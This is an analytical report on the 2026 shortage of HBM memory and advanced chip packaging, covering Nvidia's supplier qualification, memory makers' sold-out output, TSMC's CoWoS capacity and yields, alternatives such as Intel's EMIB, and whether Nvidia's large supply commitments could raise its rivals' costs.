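A memory maker cannot sell a new HBM design to Nvidia in volume until Nvidia has tested and approved it. According to TechSoda, customers check, among other things, the layout of the connections, the timing of signals and how the memory behaves when integrated with the chip. The stack has to run next to a very hot logic die, at the speed the chip requires, without using too much power. If the fault lies in the DRAM die, the maker has to redesign it and make new wafers before Nvidia can test again, so one failure can delay approval by many months.

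Samsung is the world's largest DRAM maker, but it fell behind at this stage. Reuters reported in May 2024 that Samsung's HBM3 and HBM3E had failed Nvidia's tests because of heat and power consumption, which Samsung disputed. Samsung had announced its 12-layer HBM3E in February 2024, but the Korean press first reported Nvidia's approval in September 2025. By then Nvidia was preparing to move to HBM4. Meanwhile, SK hynix had been almost the only company supplying Nvidia with HBM.

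In June 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that all three makers had qualified for Vera Rubin and were in volume production, according to a Bloomberg story reported by 钟 (2026) in *英伟达黄仁勋：三星、SK 海力士、美光通过认证，有资格供应 HBM4 内存*. With all three approved, the total supply depends on how much they can make, though qualification can still affect how Nvidia divides its orders. TechSoda concludes that Nvidia's approval now matters more than a maker's capacity. That was true of Samsung in 2024 and 2025, when it had factories but could not sell Nvidia its best memory, but it fits 2026 less well.

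### Who supplies the memory for Vera Rubin?

In June, analysts estimated that SK hynix would supply 60–70% of the HBM4 for Vera Rubin and Samsung 25–30%, according to The Next Web. Micron would supply the rest, from almost nothing to 15%. TechSoda puts Samsung's share at 20–30%. These were early estimates of how Nvidia would allocate its orders, made before most of the memory had shipped. At the time, SK hynix had just signed a multi-year agreement with Nvidia to develop and supply memory.

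Samsung announced its first commercial HBM4 shipments in February. SK hynix began mass-production shipments of 12-layer HBM4 to Nvidia only at the end of June, according to industry sources cited in *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (Wang, 2026).

Third-quarter results suggest that Samsung did better than the analysts expected. Its HBM4 revenue more than tripled from the previous quarter and made up 60% of its HBM revenue. SK hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E only in the fourth quarter (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*), so HBM4 was presumably less than half of its HBM revenue in the third. The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung had also passed SK hynix in total HBM revenue. If Bernstein is right, Samsung sold more HBM4 than SK hynix that quarter. That would not show that Samsung supplied the most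 HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin, because other companies buy HBM4 too, and SK hynix was still increasing production.

SK hynix probably stayed ahead over the whole year. TechSoda cites a projection in which SK hynix's share of all HBM, measured in bits, falls from about 59% to 50%, while Samsung's rises from about 20% to 28%.

### What memory costs

TrendForce expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At that price, a 36 GB (288-gigabit) stack would cost about $860 to $1,580, and the eight stacks on a Rubin chip would total about $6,900 to $12,700. Epoch AI estimated that a whole H200, which has half as much memory, cost about $3,480 to make.

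The price of ordinary DRAM has risen faster than most buyers could have planned for. In October, TrendForce estimated that contract prices rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, and would rise 20% in the fourth, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). Together, these increases would triple the price. Many customers probably paid less than these increases imply, since total DRAM revenue rose only 24.5% in the third quarter, to just over $192 billion.

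By December TrendForce expected prices to rise 10–15% for ordinary DRAM in the fourth quarter, or 15–20% with HBM included. 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) attributes the slowdown to long-term contracts with price ceilings, which cover nearly half of all purchases, and to PC and phone makers struggling to pay more. Neither reason means that more memory is available. For 2027 TrendForce forecasts smaller rises each quarter, ending at 0–5%, for a total of 8–31% over the year.

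Cloud companies also buy ordinary DRAM for their servers and flash memory for storage. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts DRAM and flash at 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure looks too high. TrendForce also expects these companies' total capital spending to grow by 50%, which would mean that their spending on everything except memory falls by about 9%, even though they plan to build many more data centres.

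### How far ahead the makers have sold

| Maker | Output already sold | Its own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | DRAM and HBM through 2029, counting deals still under negotiation | Shortage through 2030 |
| Samsung | All HBM for 2027 | Worse in 2027 than in 2026, and continuing in 2028 |
| Micron | Over 75% of output for 2027, including most of its HBM | Fiscal 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026, with no end in sight |

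Signed contracts cover only a little over half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Its claim about the rest depends on talks that it expects to succeed. Samsung has long-term contracts with ten large customers and is negotiating with ten more. It wants such contracts to cover 60–70% of its capacity in 2030. *Samsung's memory chip production capacity through 2029 is already booked* (Shaik, 2026) relays a separate press report that most of the company's memory output is booked through 2029.

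Micron's agreements are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays even if it no longer wants the memory. Its customers have committed $32 billion in advance, most of it in cash deposits.

Buyers without such contracts may be much worse off. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. This makes more sense as an estimate of the supply left for customers who have to buy at short notice than of the whole market, because TrendForce reported that shipments were still growing in the fourth quarter.

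### New factories

SK hynix's M15X plant in Cheongju, South Korea, shows how long an expansion takes even when it goes well. In autumn 2025, The Asia Business Daily quoted the company as saying that it had opened the plant early, after two years of construction, and was bringing in the first equipment. SK hynix expects the plant to reach full capacity at the end of 2026, more than three years after construction began.

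The next large addition is SK hynix's first factory in Yongin, also in South Korea, where it plans to increase production in 2027. It is also preparing M17, another plant in Cheongju, and a packaging plant in Indiana. Micron said in December 2025 that its first new factory in Idaho would produce wafers from mid-2027, and Samsung said in November 2025 that its fifth plant at Pyeongtaek would start operating in 2028. After producing its first wafers, a factory still needs a long time to produce qualified HBM stacks. Micron plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second half, but most of the increase will pay for buildings, as it is trying to relieve shortages in 2028 and later.

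SK hynix is also careful not to build too much. It is putting up the outer structures of its new plants ahead of schedule, but will open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. Having the buildings ready should save time if demand keeps growing. If demand weakens, SK hynix can leave them partly empty, and prices will fall less than they would have after a full expansion.

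### Could supply catch up sooner?

The memory makers have a strong financial incentive to expand. SK hynix's operating profit was 80% of its revenue in the third quarter, and Micron's gross margin was 87%, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). In the past, profits like these have led memory makers to build too many factories. Prices then collapsed, most recently in 2023, when SK hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won. Chinese companies are also developing HBM, though mainly for Chinese chips.

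Most forecasts of a long shortage come from companies that benefit when customers believe them, because worried customers sign longer contracts at higher prices. The forecasts also change quickly. In October 2025, SK hynix expected HBM to stay in short supply through 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). A year later, the company expected a general memory shortage through 2030. Forecasts that can shift by three years in one year are poor evidence about the end of the decade, even if so far they have predicted relief too soon.

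SK hynix bases much of its case on demand for HBM, saying customers are asking for more than twice what it can supply. It also expects the DRAM market to grow by around 25% in 2027. If its HBM output grew at that rate every year and demand stayed at exactly twice today's supply, it would need a little over three years to catch up, until around the end of 2029. But customers in a shortage often ask for more than they need because they expect to receive only part of it. The same growth would close the gap in less than two years if real demand is 1.5 times supply, but would never close it if demand also kept growing by 25% a year.

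Slow construction is the stronger reason to expect a long shortage. A plant that breaks ground today and takes as long as M15X will not reach full output until about 2030, so supply until 2028 will be limited mostly by the plants already under way. Larger dies will use up some of the capacity those plants add. SK hynix's management told investors that more investment and more factories do not mean more supply, because the complex new products use more resources and finer manufacturing processes no longer raise the number of bits as much as they used to.

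Long-term contracts have less effect on total supply. They mainly determine who gets the memory, though they also make new plants easier to finance by guaranteeing sales and bringing in deposits. They could also make a shortage appear to last longer. If AI companies start to need less memory, those with take-or-pay contracts will still have to pay for the amount they agreed to buy, and may stockpile it while smaller buyers go without.

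A shortage through 2027 therefore looks very likely. The Idaho, Yongin and Pyeongtaek plants could ease it in 2028 if spending on AI slows. SK hynix assumes that the largest cloud companies will raise their capital spending by more than 60% in 2027, and if AI spending keeps growing that fast, the plants probably won't ease the shortage in 2028. The forecast for 2030 depends almost entirely on demand, which nobody can measure yet.

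## Why is advanced packaging scarce, and can anyone replace TSMC?

Nvidia can't use HBM until a packaging company joins it to a logic die, and for most leading AI chips that company is TSMC. A packaging plant costs much less than a logic or memory factory, and press reports suggest that TSMC will end 2026 with about nine times the CoWoS capacity it had three years earlier. But on the July *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that packaging was still so tight that it limited his customers' growth.

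### How CoWoS works

In CoWoS-S, the version that Nvidia used for its Hopper chips, the interposer is a single piece of silicon. The process has five main steps:

1. TSMC prints wiring on a silicon wafer and makes copper-filled holes in it, much like the vias in HBM. Lithography machines can print at most 858 square millimetres in one exposure, an area called a reticle. The interposer is larger, so TSMC prints it in several exposures, and the wires have to meet exactly where the exposures join.
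2. It places tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the wafer and solders them down through many thousands of tiny bumps, a few hundredths of a millimetre apart. This is the "chip on wafer" step.
3. It fills the gaps with resin, grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper shows, and adds larger solder bumps there.
4. It cuts the wafer into modules, one for each AI chip.
5. TSMC or an outside firm solders each module to a substrate, a small circuit board with coarser wiring, then adds a lid or stiffening frame and tests the result. This is the "on substrate" step.

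A very large silicon interposer is thin and brittle, and one broken wire on it can ruin the package. According to TrendForce research cited in *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？* (蘇, 2026), silicon interposers are reaching their physical limits as chips grow and need more HBM.

CoWoS-L avoids this by using silicon only where the wiring has to be dense, mainly along the borders between neighbouring dies. TSMC embeds a small silicon bridge under each border. The rest of the interposer is a cheaper layer of plastic and copper, which carries power and the signals that need fewer wires. TSMC can test the bridges before embedding them, and throwing away a bad bridge costs far less than throwing away a whole interposer. Nvidia moved to CoWoS-L with Blackwell, so the mid-2025 shortage was in this version.

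### What can ruin a package

A bump may fail to join, a bridge may sit slightly out of place, or the resin may leave a gap. Warping is harder to avoid because it comes from the materials. Silicon expands about 3 parts per million per degree, and a typical substrate about 15. If a module 53 mm wide cools by 200 degrees after soldering, the substrate would shrink about 0.13 mm more than the silicon, but the solder holds them together, so the package bends. The height of the bend grows with the square of the width, so bigger packages are much harder to keep flat.

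CoWoS-L adds more materials that expand at different rates. In August 2024 SemiAnalysis reported that this mismatch was warping Blackwell packages and delaying the chip. Nvidia said that month it had changed a mask, one of the stencils for printing the die, to improve the yield. In October Huang said a design flaw that was entirely Nvidia's fault had lowered the yield. Neither statement named warping as the cause, though changing the die could have been a way to reduce it.

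These failures are expensive because they happen after the memory is in the package. The table shows the losses for a Rubin chip with $6,900 to $12,700 of HBM4, the range implied by TrendForce's prices for 2027.

| Packaging yield | Memory cost lost per good chip | HBM stacks lost per million good chips |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | $140 to $260 | about 163,000 |
| 90% | $770 to $1,410 | about 889,000 |

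High yields also get harder to reach as packages grow. A Blackwell package has ten large parts: two logic dies and eight memory stacks. To reach a 98% yield, TSMC must attach each part successfully 99.8% of the time, even if nothing else goes wrong. At the same success rate per part, a package with four logic dies and twelve stacks would have a yield of only 97%.

The evidence on TSMC's current yield conflicts. Three months after Chen's figure of over 98%, *TSMC Packaging Yields Give Intel a Chance* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) described yield problems that could delay AI chips. It deserves little weight, because it is an AI-drafted summary of an EE Times report and treats InFO, a process best known from phone processors, as a form of HBM packaging. Both accounts could be partly right if TSMC gets high yields on its established packages but not on its newest ones. According to 张, in October Wei called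 the yield on TSMC's largest packages very good, without giving a number.

### Bigger packages use up new capacity

Chip designers used to get more computing power from each die by shrinking its transistors. That has slowed, as Wang (2026), in *Intel takes aim at TSMC's CoWoS lead with EMIB-T*, explains, and designers rely more on packaging instead. 권 (2026), in *AI 반도체 패키징 난이도↑...인텔 EMIB· TSMC CoWoS 경쟁 재점화*, reports a faster shift from one large die to several smaller ones joined together. Packages therefore keep growing, and fewer of them fit on each wafer:

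packages per wafer ≤ wafer area ÷ interposer area

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. An interposer of 3.3 reticles takes up about 2,830 square millimetres, so a wafer can hold at most 24. At 5.5 reticles the limit is 14. The real numbers are lower because rectangles do not fill a circle. The table also shows how many square interposers fit in a straight grid, leaving a 3 mm unusable rim around the wafer.

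| Interposer size | Limit by area | Squares that fit | Share of the wafer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 24 | 16 | 64% |
| 4 reticles | 20 | 12 | 58% |
| 5 reticles | 16 | 12 | 73% |
| 5.5 reticles | 14 | 9 | 60% |
| 9 reticles | 9 | 5 | 55% |
| 14 reticles | 5 | 2 | 34% |

Designers can choose other shapes, so these counts are only a guide. In May 2024 the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo gave 3.3 reticles for Blackwell and expected about 4 for Rubin, though Nvidia had not yet settled Rubin's interposer size. The Blackwell figure is about right. Its two logic dies take up around 800 square millimetres each and its eight HBM stacks around 110 each, for a total of about 2,500, or 2.9 reticles before any gaps. TSMC now makes 5-reticle packages in volume, according to 张, and is developing versions of 9 and 14. Wei did not say whose chips use the 5-reticle size.

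If TSMC packages 130,000 wafers a month with 16 chips on each, it makes 2.08 million chips. If it expands to 200,000 wafers, 54% more, but every package grows to 5.5 reticles, it will make only 1.8 million chips, 13% fewer. Each chip could have about two-thirds more silicon and memory, however, so total computing power would still rise by nearly half. A forecast of CoWoS wafers is therefore a poor guide to the number of AI chips, but a reasonable guide to how much computing power TSMC can package, at least until packages reach 9 reticles or more and a growing share of each wafer is wasted.

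### How fast is TSMC expanding?

Epoch AI relies on estimates from SemiWiki and TrendForce for past years. The figures for 2026 and 2027 come mainly from equipment makers. 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a repost of a story by the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES, reports that TSMC had planned to reach 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 but will pass 130,000. The English version, Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), describes the 2027 figure of at least 200,000 wafers a month as "market chatter". The investment bank Mizuho raised its estimate for 2026 from 120,000 to 140,000 in July. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) relays a Taiwanese report about 2028.

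| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | over 130,000 | 东方财富网 |
| 2026 | 140,000 | Mizuho |
| 2027 | about 200,000 (target), 240,000–260,000 (optimists) | 东方财富网 |
| 2028 | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

TSMC has not confirmed any of these numbers, but they fit the forecast TrendForce cited of about 1.3 million wafers for 2026. If capacity grew steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month, TSMC could package about 1.2 million over the year. However, the newer reports may all come from the same few suppliers, so their agreement is not strong evidence, and their dates for when TSMC will reach 260,000 differ by up to a year.

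TSMC's own statements are less specific. It plans to spend 10–20% of its 2026 capital budget of $60–64 billion, or $6–13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask making and other items. According to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, advanced packaging brought in slightly over 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and the company expected a share in the low teens for 2026. When an analyst on the July call asked for the packaging budget alone, Wei replied that TSMC moves money to wherever the bottleneck is, and that test machines had also run short because some customers' chips need more testing.

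DIGITIMES reported in July that suppliers needed at least seven to nine months to deliver a packaging tool, and that TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its orders among them. A tool ordered in January 2027 would arrive between August and October, and TSMC would then have to install it and get it working reliably. TSMC told investors in July that it saw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. By October it called equipment supply tight, but said it had prepared for this with its suppliers.

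TSMC also deliberately limits how much capacity it builds, because it does not take its customers' forecasts at face value. Wei said he believed every customer told him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If ten chip designers each expect to win a fifth of the market, a supplier that believes them all will build twice the capacity it needs. TSMC sends staff to check on data centres' progress so that its chips do not end up in storage.

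### What packaging costs

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (27 October 2026) relays a TrendForce report that TSMC may raise CoWoS prices by as much as 20%. The report drew on supply-chain sources and local media, and TSMC had not confirmed it. Packaging made up about 15% of the leading designers' component spending at the end of 2025, so a 20% rise would add only about 3% to the cost of an AI chip's components, which a designer short of packaging would gladly pay for more capacity.

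TSMC could probably charge much more. In July Wei joked that he was jealous of the memory makers' profit margins, but said TSMC would not suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold because its customers could not survive it. Because TSMC charges far less than desperate buyers would pay, it has to decide who gets the capacity. Chen reported in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging, which gives smaller customers a reason to look elsewhere.

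### Intel's EMIB

Intel has the most developed alternative. Its Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge, or EMIB, also joins dies with small silicon bridges, but Intel embeds them directly in the substrate without an interposer, so the size of a round wafer does not limit the size of the package. The newer version, EMIB-T, has vertical wires through the bridges, which make it easier to supply power to HBM4.

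Intel has shipped EMIB in volume for years, mostly in its own products. It used EMIB to connect HBM to its Stratix 10 programmable chips from 2017, and later in its Sapphire Rapids server processors and its Data Center GPU Max. These products show that Intel can attach HBM reliably, but not that it can package large AI chips for other companies at a high yield using logic dies from TSMC.

Those orders were still prospects in the autumn of 2026. 蘇 reported in September that Intel was likely to win some of the demand TSMC cannot meet, and AsiaAI.FYI names custom chips for Google and Amazon as the main targets. TrendForce still expects CoWoS-L to remain the main way to package AI chips until 2028, because it is more mature and has better yields.

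TSMC has mixed incentives when it comes to Intel's success in packaging. Most of TSMC's revenue comes from making wafers, and it sells more of them if Intel can package the dies. Wei welcomed EMIB-T for that reason in July and said he hoped it would take some of the load. He also dismissed the idea that packaging orders would help Intel win wafer orders, since ASE, a large Taiwanese packaging company, had never become a rival foundry. But unlike ASE, Intel already runs advanced logic factories, so the comparison isn't very reassuring. Two weeks later, *TSMC reportedly develops EMIB-like packaging to counter Intel* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC was working on a process similar to Intel's.

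A designer that wants Intel to package a chip designed for CoWoS has to rework the chip and test it again, because the positions of the bumps and bridges, the power supply and the cooling all depend on the package. Intel can therefore do more for chips that are still in design than for those already in production.

### Other packaging companies

ASE and Amkor, an American company, are the largest firms that package chips for others. Nvidia's annual reports have listed Amkor and ASE's subsidiary SPIL among the companies that assemble, test and package its products. For CoWoS, outside firms have mostly done the "on substrate" step, while TSMC has kept most of the harder "chip on wafer" step. This lets TSMC use its space and staff for the harder work, but it does not give Nvidia a source of complete packages independent of TSMC.

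Both firms are growing. ASE told investors in 2025 that it expected revenue from leading-edge packaging and testing to rise from about $600 million in 2024 to $1.6 billion. Wang reported in July 2026 that TSMC's packaging partners were expanding, and *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) described orders moving to other foundries and to assembly and testing firms. If these companies take over more of the "chip on wafer" step, they could relieve the shortage directly.

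UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes older kinds of chips, can supply silicon interposers. It made them for AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X, a 2015 graphics card with HBM. UMC's factories suit interposers well because they do not need the latest manufacturing processes, but another company still has to attach the dies. AsiaAI.FYI names UMC and Amkor among the companies getting overflow business because of TSMC's shortage.

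Samsung could in principle supply a whole AI chip, since it makes logic dies and HBM and can package them together. Its I-Cube process also uses an interposer. Samsung has used it for Baidu's Kunlun AI chip and for Rebellions, a South Korean AI chip company, and in 2024 it won an order from Preferred Networks of Japan. All three are small customers next to Nvidia, and all also chose Samsung to make their logic dies. A large customer that wanted Samsung to package dies made by TSMC would have to persuade the two companies, which compete directly, to work together on its chip.

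### Panels instead of wafers

A rectangular panel wastes less space than a round wafer. TSMC is developing a panel-based process called CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate), and press reports describe panels 310 mm on each side. Such a panel has 36% more area than a wafer, but it holds 16 square interposers of 5.5 reticles each, compared with 9 on a wafer. For interposers of 9 reticles each, the panel holds 9 and the wafer holds 5.

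But large panels are harder to keep flat, and TSMC's existing tools handle wafers. Wei said in July that a line for a cheaper alternative to CoWoS would take about another year to mature. In October he presented CoPoS as a way to control future costs. Panels will probably matter most for the 9- and 14-reticle packages and are unlikely to ease the shortage much in 2027.

### Taiwan and Arizona

Nearly all CoWoS packaging is done in Taiwan, as is most of ASE's work. An earthquake, a power failure or a Chinese blockade could therefore stop production of most leading AI chips, even if factories elsewhere kept making dies and memory. A magnitude 6.4 earthquake in southern Taiwan in January 2025 cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion, mostly in damaged wafers, but disrupted production only briefly. A blockade could last much longer, and finished HBM from South Korea would pile up unused.

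American logic factories alone do not remove this dependence. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, but its dies still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC plans two advanced packaging plants in Arizona, according to Roadshowing, which summarises company earnings calls. In January 2026 TSMC said it was applying for permits to start building the first. In July it raised its planned Arizona investment by $100 billion to $265 billion. Wei said the extra money would pay for perhaps four or more plants, counting both logic and packaging, but declined to give a schedule.

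Amkor may package CoWoS chips in Arizona before TSMC does. In October 2024, the two companies agreed that TSMC would buy packaging services, including CoWoS, from a plant Amkor was planning nearby. A year later, Amkor raised its planned investment there to $7 billion and said it expected production to begin in early 2028. Nvidia has also named SPIL as a partner for packaging and testing in Arizona.

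TSMC plans to build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad, and it is considering Texas for another site. The first Arizona packaging lines will let the United States finish some of its own AI chips, but Taiwan will probably still package most of the world's supply at the end of the decade.

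## How does Nvidia secure supply, and does this harm competition?

Memory makers have already sold most of their HBM for 2027, and TSMC can't meet demand for packaging or its most advanced wafers. A chip designer that waits until it needs parts may not get enough, so Nvidia promises to buy parts and factory capacity years ahead. These supply commitments totaled $119 billion in April 2026 and $279 billion in July. By late October they had reached $390 billion, according to Shilov and Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. Contracts this large could leave too few parts for Nvidia's rivals, but they could also persuade suppliers to build more factories.

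### What Nvidia has agreed to buy

In its report for the quarter that ended on 26 July, Nvidia (2026) gave the years in which it expects to pay the $279 billion:

| Period | Payments due |
|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 (to January 2027) | $92 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | $87 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $88 billion |
| Fiscal 2030 | $6 billion |
| Fiscal 2031 | $5 billion |
| Fiscal 2032 and later | $1 billion |

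About 96% of the money falls due by January 2029. The $92 billion for the second half of fiscal 2027 is roughly twice Nvidia's cost of producing everything it sold in the first half. Nvidia has to buy parts months before it sells a system, so some of this money is presumably for systems it will sell in fiscal 2028.

These sums look less extraordinary next to Nvidia's growth forecast. In August it expected revenue to grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028, with a gross margin of 72–73%. If revenue in the last quarter of fiscal 2027 only matches the third quarter's $115.8 billion, fiscal 2028 revenue would be about $696 billion under that forecast, and production costs would be about $190 billion. The July commitments would cover about a year and a half of those costs. Nvidia still had a lot left to buy, which may be why it added $111 billion in the following quarter.

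Nvidia's supply commitments rose by $160 billion from April to July, from $119 billion to $279 billion. Nvidia describes them as "primarily memory and manufacturing facilities" and does not give a figure for memory alone. Many reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*, gave the whole increase as Nvidia's commitment to memory. The memory total could be even higher than $160 billion, since some of the earlier $119 billion was probably for memory too. The Korean news agency Yonhap attributed the $279 billion mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron (정, 2026, *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"*).

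### How firm are the promises?

Nvidia's agreements let suppliers buy materials and parts in advance, according to criteria that Nvidia sets. Before it places firm orders, Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of the agreements, though it may have to pay for the change. It warns investors that it may be unable to reduce its commitments if demand is lower than expected.

Nvidia recorded $3.1 billion in charges in the first half of fiscal 2026 for purchases it had agreed to make but no longer needed after the United States restricted exports of the H20.

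Some suppliers, including Micron, also want cash in advance, though Micron has not said how much of its customers' deposits comes from Nvidia. Nvidia has made such payments for years, and its annual report for fiscal 2024 listed about $5 billion of prepaid supply and capacity agreements. In July 2026, all its prepaid expenses and other current assets totaled only $3.4 billion. That total would not include long-term deposits, but Nvidia seems to rely much more on promises to pay later than on paying in advance.

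Nvidia also shares its forecasts with suppliers. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Huang said that the company was forecasting revenue a full year ahead for the first time. He wanted customers, shareholders and suppliers to have the same information because they were all investing so much. Customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's revenue would double in fiscal 2028, but the company expected to have enough supply for only 70% growth. Fortune (2026) quoted Huang as saying that everyone in the supply chain was "running flat out".

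A forecast alone may not persuade a supplier to build a factory, and TSMC openly discounts what its customers tell it. A commitment is more convincing, since Nvidia loses money if its forecast is wrong.

### Joint development and the SK Group agreement

Nvidia also develops memory with its suppliers. This should help both sides avoid the long qualification delays that hurt Samsung in 2024 and 2025, because they can settle speed, power use and heat before the memory maker starts production. The supplier also has a better idea of what Nvidia will buy two or three years later.

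On 24 July 2026 Nvidia and SK Group, the parent of SK hynix, announced a partnership worth more than $500 billion. Some of that is for memory, which SK hynix would supply to Nvidia over the long term while helping it develop future generations of memory, including HBM. The rest is for a data centre of up to 2 gigawatts that SK Telecom, another SK company, would build with Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia (2026) expects the first part of the data centre to open in 2027.

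The two sides signed letters of intent, which normally state a plan without obliging anyone to buy. They did not say how the $500 billion divides between memory and data centres. Huang said in August that a gigawatt of data centre now costs about $60 billion, so 2 gigawatts would cost about $120 billion. That would leave at least $380 billion for memory, more than Nvidia had committed to all its suppliers two days after the announcement. Either much of the memory purchase was not yet binding, or the total includes other things, such as later replacements of data centre hardware.

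Money would also flow both ways, with SK Telecom buying Nvidia's systems and Nvidia buying SK hynix's memory. It would therefore be wrong to add the $500 billion to Nvidia's supply commitments or treat it as the price of a memory contract.

### Nvidia's bargaining power over memory makers

Nvidia buys more HBM than anyone else and decides whose memory it will accept. All three makers have now qualified for Vera Rubin, so Nvidia can also move orders between them. In a normal market, this would give Nvidia a lot of power over prices.

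Nvidia dominates purchases of HBM, but its suppliers can use the same wafers to make ordinary DRAM, which has become very profitable and has many other buyers. The whole DRAM industry earned just over $192 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $770 billion a year at that rate. Even if Nvidia spent all of the $87 billion scheduled for fiscal 2028 on memory, that would be only about 11% of the annual figure.

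Nvidia's margin forecasts suggest that memory makers have more bargaining power than Nvidia. Its gross margin was 75% in the July quarter. In August its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and forecast a margin of 74% for the next quarter and 71–72% for the one after. Nvidia's cost of sales would then be $28–29 per $100 of revenue, up from $25. Kress said that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in 2027.

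Nvidia's margin in the October quarter was 74.8%, so the decline began more slowly than it had predicted. Nvidia is raising its own prices from the first quarter of fiscal 2028. In August it expected margins for the year to stay below 75% even with those increases, which suggests it can't pass on the whole cost. Micron's gross margin, by comparison, is 87%.

Nvidia's purchases could harm competition by making memory too expensive or too scarce for its rivals. This differs from economists' frequent worry that a dominant buyer will buy less to force prices down. Nvidia is buying as much as it can, and Kress acknowledged that AI construction is a large cause of the memory shortage.

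### How buying more can hurt rivals

Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can gain by making an input more expensive, even though it also has to pay the higher price, if its rivals suffer more and lose sales to it. Ignoring any rise in the price of the finished product, the strategy pays if:

profit on sales taken from rivals > extra cost of the company's own inputs

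Suppose Nvidia makes 10 million chips a year, and buying extra memory raises the cost of each one by $1,000. Nvidia pays $10 billion more. If it earns $30,000 on each additional chip it sells, it needs to take about 333,000 sales from rivals, or 3.3% of its volume, to break even. A company with high margins needs relatively few extra sales to make this strategy worthwhile.

Nvidia's high margins also make it easier to absorb higher component costs. Suppose Nvidia and a rival each spend $12,500 to make a chip, but Nvidia sells its chip for $50,000 and the rival sells its chip for $25,000. If the memory for each chip becomes $3,000 more expensive, Nvidia's profit per chip falls by 8% and the rival's by 24%.

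In a severe shortage, the amount left for rivals may matter more than the price. The next table starts with 100 units of memory, of which Nvidia buys 70, and assumes that supply grows to 125 units the following year.

| Growth in Nvidia's purchases | Units for Nvidia | Units left for others | Change for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 87.5 | 37.5 | +25% |
| 40% | 98 | 27 | −10% |
| 60% | 112 | 13 | −57% |

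If a buyer that already has 70% of the supply increases its purchases faster than total supply grows, its rivals' share can shrink quickly. This can happen even if Nvidia doesn't intend to harm its rivals, since it could sign the same contracts just to meet its own customers' demand.

### Do Nvidia's contracts raise rivals' costs?

The argument that Nvidia harms competition by securing supply holds only if the inputs are scarce and have few other sources. HBM and packaging fit both conditions well. The argument is weaker for advanced logic wafers, because Nvidia buys only a small share of them.

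To harm competition, the contracts must also keep supply away from rivals. Nvidia has not disclosed any agreement that stops a memory maker or TSMC from serving other chip designers. Samsung alone has long-term memory contracts with ten large customers. Nvidia has, however, disclosed an exclusive arrangement on the customer side. A planned Ohio data-centre campus for OpenAI will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions, in return for Nvidia's financial guarantees.

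Reserving more than half of TSMC's packaging capacity can leave rivals short, even without an exclusivity clause. Contracts would be most worrying if they obliged a supplier to hold capacity for Nvidia but let Nvidia cancel cheaply, because Nvidia could then keep capacity from competitors without being certain to use or pay for it. Nvidia can cancel some of its agreements before it places firm orders, but it has not said how many, how much it would owe if it cancelled, or whether the supplier may sell the capacity to someone else in the meantime.

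Hoarded parts might show up in Nvidia's inventory, which does not look excessive. In July, Nvidia held $31.6 billion of inventory, equal to about 17 weeks of production costs at that quarter's rate. A chip takes about 16 weeks to go from logic die production to shipment, and Nvidia was also preparing to launch Vera Rubin. But inventory would not include factory capacity that Nvidia had reserved and not used.

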